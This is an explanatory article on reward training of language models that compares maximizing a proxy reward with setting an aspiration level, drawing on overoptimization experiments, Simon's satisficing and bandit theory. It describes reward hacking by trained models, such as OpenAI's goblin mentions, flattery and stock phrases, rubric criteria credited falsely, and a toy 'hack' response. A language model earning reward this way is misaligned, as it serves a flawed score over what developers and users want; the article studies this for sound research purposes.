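# Reward targets versus reward maximization in training language models

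## How reward training works and how models come to exploit the reward

In reward training, developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that its answers score higher on some measure of quality. This score, called the reward, is an imperfect measure of what the developers want. Standard methods try to maximize the average reward, and the resulting models often earn part of it by exploiting flaws in the score. An alternative borrowed from behavioral economics sets an aspiration level, a reward that counts as good enough, and stops pushing the model to score higher once it reaches that level.

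OpenAI trained its models for ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this reward unintentionally favored mentions of goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, answers that mentioned either creature tended to score higher than answers to the same problem that did not. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. One goblin "could be harmless, even charming", but the reward tended to favor a version with a goblin even when an answer was already as playful as any reader wished, so training kept moving the model toward goblins. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. A reward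 target would have removed the pressure only if answers without goblins had already reached it. The central question for the proposal is whether training should keep raising a score once readers are satisfied.

### From a prompt to an updated model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the complete response as the action. The base policy is the model before reward training. It has usually been pretrained on a large body of text and has then learned the question-and-answer format by imitating example answers. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this setting is much simpler than the usual one in reinforcement learning. In the standard setup for language models, an episode consists of one prompt and one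 response, graded with a single number.

That number can come from a reward model, which is a second language model altered to output a score instead of text. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit the reward model so that its scores, r_A and r_B, give the probability that people prefer response A to response B as 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, which makes it harder to define a good-enough score. For InstructGPT, whose training recipe ChatGPT followed, OpenAI used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

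Some tasks allow a checkable reward instead. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs code against tests, and returns pass or fail. Rubrics fall between the two approaches. Each prompt has a list of criteria, a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In each training step of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the current policy generates several responses to the same prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of rubric rewards, uses sixteen. The scorer gives each response a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. It then updates the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable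 and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how far one update can go. The updated policy generates the next batch of responses.

Because the group's mean reward is subtracted, the update does not reflect how good the answers were in absolute terms. Four responses with rewards of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four responses with rewards of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16 have exactly the same advantages. In the first group, the response that scored 0.90 becomes less probable, even though it is good, because the other three scored higher.

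Left alone, this process can carry a policy a long way from the fluent model it started as. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty for distance. In words, KL-regularized training looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus a weighted measure of how far it has moved from the base policy. In symbols:

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π writes to it, r the reward, π₀ the base policy, and E the average over prompts and responses. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If every response the policy writes is about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the base policy, the divergence is one nat. The penalty is especially large when the trained policy favors text that the base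 policy would almost never write.

The weight β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the starting policy. A large β keeps the policy close to that starting point, and a small one lets the optimizer move further to increase reward. According to Lambert, a KL penalty of this kind was still the most popular form of regularization in 2026. The objective has an exact solution, which is a reweighting of the base policy. In the objective's first term, an additional unit of reward counts as much when reward is already high as when it is low, so the optimizer stops increasing reward only where the penalty for moving further outweighs the gain.

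### Reward hacking and overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score used in training. The true value of a response is how good it is by the designers' standard, which researchers usually have to estimate by asking people or a stronger model. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal, and the goblins are a mild example. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true value falls.

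Some authors define reward hacking more narrowly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts an earlier formal definition, under which hacking occurs only when a policy trained on a proxy that correlates with the true reward ends up with less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above the base policy's has overoptimized but not hacked. A reward target would prevent that fall, so the broader definition, which counts it as hacking, fits this subject better.

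Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. According to Lambert, an overoptimized model gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but those gains no longer track the intended goal. In early chat models, the signs of overoptimization were stock phrases such as "Certainly!", heavy hedging, flattery and constant apology.

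An imperfect proxy produces this pattern only if its errors favor the kind of response that optimization selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of a proxy with harmless errors, one that equals the true value plus a constant. Every score is off by the same amount, so the responses are still ranked correctly and picking the top scorer does no harm.

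### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Measuring how true value declines as a model is optimized against a proxy reward requires many human judgments, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the true value. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against the proxies and measured the results with the gold model.

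The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning (mostly without a KL penalty) and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. It still shifts the distribution of responses away from the base policy's. A standard estimate of the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

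In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each setup, the gold score R above the base policy's level followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b the damage. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), half the distance at which the whole gain is gone. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), about 37% of the distance at which the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

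Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain why the true score falls instead of leveling off. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true value on average, however high the proxy climbs. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause, and they mainly suspect responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the proxy will keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. The case for stopping at an aspiration level therefore depends on there being a fall to avoid. If the error is only noise of the kind described above, stopping early gives up real gains.

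Adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping the run early. According to the paper, this finding may be sensitive to the experiment's settings. A bigger limitation is that the gold model is itself a model of human preferences, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what people mark as better and what they actually want.

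### What later experiments add

One remedy is to refresh the reward model as the policy changes. Developers collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but their formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds should add b·d·log k to the final gold score, provided the constants stay the same from round to round.

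Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judges. Each of four rounds collected its preferences on 1,000 instructions to train a proxy reward model, which was then used to train a 410-million-parameter policy. The proxy came closer to the gold model with each round. After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed roughly 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even that far out. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every variant they tried.

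This remedy worked better when Wolf and colleagues trained each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds instead of the latest batch alone. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust choice. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth. This suggests that damage from one overlong round persists. It does not quite refute the 2022 formula, which assumes many short rounds, because each round here lasted 6,000 update steps.

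The pattern also appears in training that doesn't use learned reward models of the 2022 type. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar degradation for direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without building a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues found the pattern when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a weak judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge grade the model's answers to a different set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak within 600 steps.

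The stronger judge also makes errors, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down and could not make it turn downward. The reward on the training task is more relevant here. It averaged 98.0% of the maximum over the last 200 steps of the medical run, so the model had almost nothing left to gain under the rubric while training continued.

### A better reward, less movement, or a different goal

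One way to respond is to improve the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong judge on the same medical rubrics and checked both against a panel of three frontier models. Over training, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. Even so, when judges compared whole responses without the rubric, they preferred the base model to the one trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric did little to penalize those faults.

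*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall in the gold judge's score with ordinary judges, but very high gold scores with judges that reason before scoring. *Checking the Checkers* interprets results like these as hacking that had moved to the gold judge, which gave the policy's outputs high scores they did not deserve.

Another response keeps the reward but limits how far training moves the model from the base policy, through a KL penalty or a fixed KL budget, measured in nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how large the budget should be in a simplified model with normally distributed true values. The achievable gain grows as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller.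 The budget should therefore grow only with that logarithm, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons closely fit the predicted dependence on data, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits about as well.

An aspiration level changes the goal without changing the reward or the base policy. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a maximizer that harvests as many apples as possible and an agent with an aspiration that aims for an expected harvest equal to a set number. A target caps the useful reward, while a limit on movement caps the policy's distance from the base policy. Distance and reward do not always rise together because, as Gao and colleagues observe, a policy can drift far without gaining any reward, or change its behavior substantially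 with a small, well-aimed shift.

Their data give some support to using the proxy reward to decide when to stop optimizing. When the gold score was plotted against KL divergence, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked very different, and reinforcement learning needed far more nats for the same effect. The curves were much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, though the one for reinforcement learning peaked higher. A stopping point stated in reward might therefore carry over from one method to another better than one stated in nats. It would still have to be below the proxy reward at which the true value starts to fall, and nobody knows where that is in an ordinary training run, because there is no gold model to check against.

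## Satisficing and aspiration levels in behavioral economics

Herbert Simon brought the term "aspiration level" from psychology into economics in the 1950s. Economists usually assumed that a decision maker knows all the options, can value every outcome and picks the best. Simon (1955) wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that there was no evidence of people making such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed searching only until an option is good enough, which requires less knowledge and computation. A year later he called this satisficing. Whether satisficing supports the idea of a reward target depends on why the search stops, because a decision maker who stops only to save effort will still take a higher reward when it takes no extra effort.

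### Selling a house

In the simplest version of Simon's model, a payoff is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the aspiration level is the boundary between them. Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Suppose the buyers would offer $13,500, $14,200, $16,000 and $25,000, in that order. The seller refuses the first two offers and accepts the third, without ever seeing the $25,000 offer.

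When options have several possible outcomes, the decision maker looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions. Eight further moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal lines of play, but by searching only for a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

Many options may meet the aspiration level, or none may. Güth (2008) points out in *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing* that achievable aspirations leave a much larger set of acceptable choices than optimality does. In Simon's model, the decision maker takes the first satisfactory option found, so the order of search determines the choice. The aspiration level falls if no satisfactory option is found and rises if such options are easy to find. Simon called this adjustment "a vague principle" and gave no formula for it. The decision maker can also respond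 to failure by looking beyond the options considered so far, and Simon described an organism that relies more on this response as more persistent.

Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, shifted the focus from the chooser to its environment. In his memoir, *Models of My Life*, Simon describes it as a formal model, based on the metaphor of a maze, of how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level. The organism wanders along branching paths with food at scattered points, sees only a short way ahead and can store a limited amount. It survives by heading for food whenever it sees some, without ranking all the paths it might take. "Evidently, organisms adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize,'" Simon wrote. Whether this rule keeps the organism alive depends on how common food is, and Miłkowski (2016) notes in *Models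 of Environment* that the structure of the environment was one of the most important factors in Simon's theory.

### Saving effort or having enough

Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both prices were very satisfactory. One of his answers was that the seller may never have both offers at once. The choice is then between today's offer and whatever may come later, and a seller who knows how likely the various offers are can calculate the lowest price worth accepting.

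Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell by the fourth day. On day four the seller takes any offer, which will be $15,000 on average, and should therefore refuse anything lower on day three. The seller then has a half chance of selling on day three, at an average of $17,500, and otherwise waits for an expected $15,000. These average $16,250, which is the best acceptance price for day two. The same calculation gives about $16,950 for day one. Simon derived the general rule in an appendix. On any day, the best acceptance price equals the expected sale price if the seller waits and chooses well afterwards.

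Economists call such a threshold a reservation value. Search costs can produce one even without a deadline. In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, Rosenfeld and Kraus consider a shopper who visits stores to find a cheap television. Prices follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and each visit costs 15. The shopper should stop at the first price of 789 or less, because below that point another visit lowers the price by less than 15 on average. If a visit cost 1, the threshold would be about 560. If visits were free, the shopper would have no reason to stop before visiting every store.

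This shopper follows a satisficing rule in order to minimize total cost, and the threshold matters only because finding another option has a cost. If one store offers the same television at 780 and at 600, the shopper pays 600, even though both prices meet the threshold. An agent that only wanted a good enough price would be indifferent between the two.

Reward training is more like choosing within a single store than searching a street of stores, because the algorithm has already scored several responses to the same prompt and can favor the highest without extra computation. A developer might still stop a run early to save computing time, but then cheaper computing would justify a longer run and a higher reward. Holding a language model at a target therefore requires a reason to forgo higher reward even when obtaining it takes no extra computation.

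Simon's other answer to the objection comes closer to such a reason. If each additional dollar is worth much less to the seller than the one before, a payoff with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may approximate the seller's preferences well. It is still an approximation, because this seller likes $25,000 slightly better than $16,000. In a few cases, getting more has no value at all. A chess player who sees a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also mates, since all wins count the same, and the creature in the maze has no use for food it can't eat or store.

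The case for a reward target differs from all of these. Developers may always want better answers, but they would stop increasing the reward to avoid overoptimizing a proxy. Evidence that people satisfice cannot establish whether such overoptimization occurs.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of work, reports that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective under uncertainty. Simon's seller needs nearly complete information about future offers to calculate the best acceptance price. Without it, the seller can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. A developer who does not know where a proxy reward becomes misleading is also working under uncertainty. The parallel is loose, though, because not knowing which payoffs will come is a different problem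 from measuring them wrongly.

### Several goals without a common scale

A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige but have no rate for trading one for another. In his 1955 paper, Simon handled this by setting a separate aspiration level for each component of the payoff and accepting only an option that reaches all of them. Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten developed the idea into aspiration adaptation theory in a 1962 paper in German, which Selten restated more formally in English in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996).

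In this theory, each goal has a scale of separate steps. The possible combinations of steps form a grid, and the current aspiration is one point on it. An urgency order determines which goal the decision maker tries to raise first. If the current aspiration turns out to be impossible, the decision maker lowers one particular goal, called the retreat variable.

Suppose a firm aims for a profit of $2 million and a market share of 10%, and finds that it can reach both. Profit is more urgent, so the firm tries $3 million with the same share, which is also feasible. A profit of $4 million is not feasible, so the firm keeps the $3 million goal and tries a 15% share, which is. If it cannot raise either goal by another step, it stops and carries out the plan. A firm that started by aiming for $4 million and 20% would have to lower one goal, called the retreat variable, step by step until it reached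 a feasible combination, and then try to move up again.

Selten (2011) described experimental tests of the theory in the lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*. Participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods, knowing only the direction in which one variable affected another. They chose their own goals, and a computer told them whether a combination of goal levels was feasible and whether they could improve on it. In 92% of periods they ended up with more than one goal. They tended to raise exactly one level when they could, to lower exactly one when they had to, and to act once no improvement was possible. The theory predicted these moves much better than chance. The most successful participant earned more than 94% of the highest achievable profit.

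Rosenfeld and Kraus (2012), in *Modeling agents based on aspiration adaptation theory*, studied how people solve optimization and negotiation problems. They found that the overwhelming majority of people, and of the software agents people wrote, used key elements of aspiration adaptation theory even when they could have implemented an optimal solution.

None of this shows decision makers passing up an available improvement. In Selten's theory, the firm stops raising its aspiration levels only when no further increase is feasible. The theory therefore describes how the firm can proceed without an exchange rate between goals, but gives it no reason to want less. The separate level for each goal does carry over to reward targets, where it prevents a surplus in one goal from making up for a shortfall in another. Some methods that set separate thresholds for a language model's rewards use this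 idea.

### Levels that follow experience

Later work replaced Simon's vague principle with a formula:

new level = w × old level + (1 − w) × latest payoff

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a larger w makes the aspiration level change more slowly. With w = 0.9, a level of 50 and a payoff of 70, the new level is 52. Further payoffs of 70 raise it to 53.8 and then 55.4, and after ten payoffs in total it reaches 63. If the first payoff had been 30, the level would have dropped to 48. With w = 0.5, a single payoff of 70 would have raised the level from 50 to 60.

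Game theorists asked what happens when two people who learn in this way interact repeatedly. Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which, for instance, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) studied players who compare an action's payoff with their aspiration level rather than with the other action's payoff. They repeat their last action unless its payoff fell below that level, in which case they may switch, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Each player's aspiration level moves toward the payoffs they receive, with an occasional random disturbance. If the levels change slowly enough and the disturbances are rare enough,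 both players end up cooperating most of the time.

*Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) explains why cooperation can survive a lapse. Suppose both players cooperate and have aspiration levels near 3. One of them tries defecting, earns 5 and is inclined to do it again. The other earns 0 and starts defecting too. Now both earn 1, well below their aspiration levels, and both become more likely to go back to cooperating.

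The same three economists let aspiration levels adjust between rounds in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (2001). The players meet many times within a round while their levels stay fixed, and then each player's level moves according to the gap between it and the player's average payoff. An earlier summary of this line of work, *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (1998), describes which outcomes are stable when each player settles on a single action. Some are efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other. Mutual defection is also stable, because a player who experiments with cooperation earns 0 and goes back to defecting, while the other player earns 5 and isn't disappointed.

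Satisficing players can reach an optimum without calculating one. In games where both players always receive the same payoff, the only stable outcome is the one with the highest payoff. Satisficing firms that compete on price or quantity without capacity limits settle on maximal collusion if they settle on single actions.

A single agent whose aspiration level rises with its success drifts toward maximizing. Suppose its options are worth 60, 70 and 100. While it earns 70, its level approaches 70 and it has no reason to change. If it tries the option worth 100 by accident, it is satisfied and stays, and its level climbs toward 100, so 70 no longer satisfies it. An accidental move to the option worth 60 has no lasting effect, because the agent is dissatisfied and moves on. As long as accidents continue and the level changes slowly, the agent tends to keep an accidental change only if the new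 option is worth more.

The group average in GRPO acts like an aspiration level that resets to the policy's current performance at every step, so a response that counts as a success early in training can count as a failure later. A reward target that rose with recent rewards would therefore give little protection against overoptimization. To give more, the target has to stay fixed or change for reasons other than the policy's own success.

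### Satisficing bandits

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. The usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible, but in the satisficing version it is to find an arm whose average reward reaches a given level S. An algorithm for this version, SAT-UCB, chooses among the arms whose observed averages reach S. If there are none, it uses a standard method that favors the arm with the highest plausible average, and so keeps trying arms it has little data on.

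Risk-sensitive satisficing, which Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) analyze in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, uses a single formula in both situations. It picks the arm with the highest value of

share of past trials × (observed average reward − S)

Suppose arm A has averaged 0.70 over 80 trials and arm B has averaged 0.75 over 20. With S = 0.6, the values are 0.08 for A and 0.03 for B, so the algorithm stays with A, although B has a slightly higher average. With S = 0.9, both arms fall short and the values are −0.16 and −0.03, so the algorithm switches to B, the less-tried arm. Similarly, foraging animals tend to prefer reliable food sources when they expect to meet their needs and variable ones when they do not.

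The choice of S largely determines how the algorithm behaves. If S lies between the true averages of the best and second-best arms, only the best arm is good enough, so satisficing amounts to maximizing. The algorithm's regret, which is its total expected loss compared with always choosing the best arm, then stays below a finite limit. If S is above every arm's true average, the algorithm keeps trying all the arms, in inverse proportion to how far each arm's average falls short of S. With S = 1 and two arms that average 0.8 and 0.5, it continues to give about 29% of its trials to the worse arm.

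Shinriki and colleagues tested this on eight arms with randomly drawn payout probabilities, averaging over 1,000 simulations. When S was between the payout probabilities of the best two arms, risk-sensitive satisficing had lower regret than an improved version of SAT-UCB. When S was 1, its regret grew linearly. A modified version that lowers S as evidence accumulates avoided most of this loss and again had lower regret than the improved SAT-UCB. The results cover only rewards of 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities, and there is no proof that the adjustment rule is optimal.

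The adjustment depends on how strong the evidence is that no other arm beats the current leader. If the leader has averaged 0.8 and the only other arm 0.5, S falls from 1 to about 0.95 after five trials of the other arm, and to just over 0.80 after twenty. The rule never lowers S below the leader's average, so it replaces an impossible target with the highest one that looks achievable. This makes sense when the reward is what the designer wants, but when the reward is a faulty proxy, the rule would bring back the pressure to maximize that proxy.

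Regret also counts any reward below the maximum as a loss, so it cannot reflect a benefit from stopping early. An alternative measure, proposed with SAT-UCB, counts only shortfalls below S. If S is unattainable, however, every choice still counts as a loss. Likewise, if no response from a language model could reach the target, training would keep pushing for more reward as if there were no target.

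## Five ways to write an aspiration level into training

Once developers choose an aspiration level a on the scale of the proxy reward, they can write it into training in at least five ways. They can cap the reward at a, or penalize any distance from a. They can keep only the base policy's responses that score at least a, or hold the average reward at a. They can also train a model on responses labeled with their rewards, then ask it for a response with reward a. The methods differ most in how they treat responses that score above a, which include the most successful reward hacks.

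A small example brings out the differences. Suppose a base policy answers a prompt in only four ways:

| Response | Base probability | Proxy reward | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 0.19 | 2 | 2 |
| Hack | 0.01 | 5 | −5 |

The proxy reward matches the true value for the first three responses but is far too high for the hack. The base policy has an average proxy reward of 0.73 and an average true value of 0.63. A policy that maximizes the proxy reward always gives the hack, which has a true value of −5. The best policy always gives the good response, which has a true value of 2. The calculations below leave out the KL penalty that developers usually add to the reward.

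### Capping the reward or penalizing distance

A capped reward replaces r with

min(r, a)

With a = 2, the four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 2. The cap does not penalize overshooting, so all responses that reach a earn the same reward. A policy that maximizes the capped reward never gives the poor or fair response, but the reward does not determine how the policy splits its probability between the good response and the hack. If training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, they keep the 19-to-1 ratio they had under the base policy. The policy then gives the good response 95% of the time and the hack 5%, for a true value of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 5 = 1.65.

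The cap applies to each response separately, so a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on another. The average reward for one hack and one poor response is 2.5 without the cap and 1 with it.

In GRPO, the cap changes the advantages. In the earlier group of responses with rewards of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, a cap of 0.90 makes all four count as 0.90, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a fault because learning stalls when every response in a group earns the same reward, but a cap is meant to stop learning once every response reaches it. If the lowest reward is 0.80 instead of 0.90, the other three responses each get an advantage of about 0.58, however far above the cap they are.

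The squared-distance reward is

−(r − a)²

With a = 2, the responses score −4, −1, 0 and −9. The hack now ranks below the poor response, and the maximizing policy always gives the good one, for a true value of 2. This reward also applies to each response separately, but it penalizes overshooting as much as falling short by the same amount. In the GRPO group above, a target of 0.90 gives advantages of 1.00, 0.71, −0.14 and −1.57, so training now favors the response with the lowest proxy reward. The squared distance flattens near the target, but GRPO cancels this effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation. A group whose rewards all lie within a thousandth of the target can produce advantages as large as those from a group whose rewards are far from it.

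Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, proposed the squared form for several rewards at once, calling it PPO-SAT. Each reward has its own target, and the policy minimizes the weighted sum of the squared distances from the rewards to their targets. They set each target at the reward's proxy point, the value above which a further increase in that reward is associated with lower true value.

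Penalizing overshooting also penalizes responses that deserve their high scores. Suppose the policy could also give an excellent response whose proxy reward and true value are both 3. Squared distance gives it −1, the same as the fair response, so training would suppress it. The capped reward gives it 2, the same as the good response.

### Conditioning the base policy

Developers can also leave the reward alone and discard the base policy's responses that fall short:

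π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) / P₀(r ≥ a) if r(x, y) ≥ a, and 0 otherwise

P₀(r ≥ a) is the probability that the base policy reaches the level. With a = 2, this is 0.20, so the good response rises from 19% to 95% and the hack from 1% to 5%. The true value is again 1.65. The capped reward gives the same result if ties are split in the base policy's ratio, but here that ratio follows from the definition. The method requires each response to reach a, but does not favor or penalize responses for exceeding it. No response becomes more than five times as probable as before, and quantilization bases its guarantees on this kind of limit.

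In practice, developers sample many responses, keep those that pass and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning of this kind solves a maximization problem. It gives the largest first-order gain in the success rate possible within a limit on movement from the base policy, measured by chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average of (likelihood ratio − 1)² over the base policy's responses. In the example, the ratio is 5 for the good response and the hack and 0 for the other two, so the divergence is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. The success rate rises from 20% to 100%, which is also a relative gain of 4. Russo shows that the relative gain in a single choice always equals the chi-squared divergence.

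Conditioning on success changes a policy little when success depends mostly on luck. In Russo's example, a policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating only the successful choices raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available gain. This cannot happen with whole responses if the scorer always gives the same response the same reward, because the response alone then determines whether it passes.

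### Fixing the average

A target for the average leaves individual rewards free. Among all policies whose average proxy reward is a, developers look for the one closest to the base policy:

minimize over π: KL( π ‖ π₀ ), subject to E[ r ] = a

The solution multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With a = 2, the policy gives the poor response about 19% of the time, the fair one 25%, the good one 35% and the hack 21%. This policy hits the target exactly, but its true value is about −0.08, which is lower than the base policy's.

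This happens because the target applies only to the average reward, so a hack worth 5 can make up for poor responses worth 0. A policy that always gives the good response averages a reward of 2, but so does one that gives the hack 40% of the time and the poor response the rest, with a true value of −2. Overshooting the target is penalized only when the average does it, not when a single response does. With a target of 0.5, training would lower the base policy's average from 0.73.

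A standard identity shows what squared distance adds:

E[ (r − a)² ] = (E[r] − a)² + Var(r)

Squared distance penalizes the spread of rewards as well as an average that misses the target. The average reward of the policy above equals the target, so its expected squared distance is just its variance, 2.87. The base policy's expected squared distance is 2.39, which makes it better by this measure.

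The choice of KL divergence also matters. The policy with the average target gives the hack four times as often as the conditioned policy, yet its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.62 nats, compared with 1.61 for the conditioned policy. Its chi-squared divergence is slightly larger, 4.3 against 4. Russo shows that for a fixed chi-squared limit, the largest probability a policy can give a rare response shrinks with the square root of the response's base probability. For a fixed KL limit, it shrinks only with the inverse of the logarithm of the base probability. If a response with a base probability of 1% became 10,000 times rarer, the largest probability would fall a hundredfold under the chi-squared limit but only threefold under the KL limit.

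In ξ-PPO, Moskovitz and colleagues train toward an average target using a weight that changes during the run. The policy's total reward is a reward for staying close to the base policy plus the proxy reward multiplied by this weight. The weight increases while the average proxy reward is below the target and decreases while the average is above it. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the proxy reward down. If developers require only that the average be at least the target, the weight cannot go below zero, and the average may drift above the target.

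### Asking for a reward

The remaining method comes from *Decision Transformer* (2021), which treats reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. In the training data, each action follows a number called the return-to-go, the total reward still to come in that episode. After training, the user enters the total reward they want, and the program subtracts each reward as the model receives it. If the user asks for 10 and the first action brings a reward of 3, the next return-to-go is 7.

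A language model that gets one reward per response needs only one number as its target. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a version for an 8-billion-parameter model that puts the reward score in the prompt during both training and use.

If the model learns perfectly, Bayes' rule determines the resulting policy. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the method multiplies each action's probability by the likelihood that the action leads to the requested return, divided by the policy's overall likelihood of reaching that return. For a single response, this means conditioning the base policy on r = a instead of r ≥ a. In the example, a request for 2 produces the good response every time, for a true value of 2.

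An ideal model of this kind is indifferent among responses that score exactly a and excludes those that score more. If the response alone determines the reward, each response scores a. If luck also affects the reward, the model imitates actions that once led to a return of a but may not do so again.

### Moving the level

All of these results depend on the choice of a. The average true value in the example changes as follows when developers set other levels:

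| Method | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capped reward, ties in the base ratio | 1.26 | 1.65 | −5 |
| Squared distance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditioning on r ≥ a | 1.26 | 1.65 | −5 |
| Average target | 0.68 | −0.08 | −1.45 |
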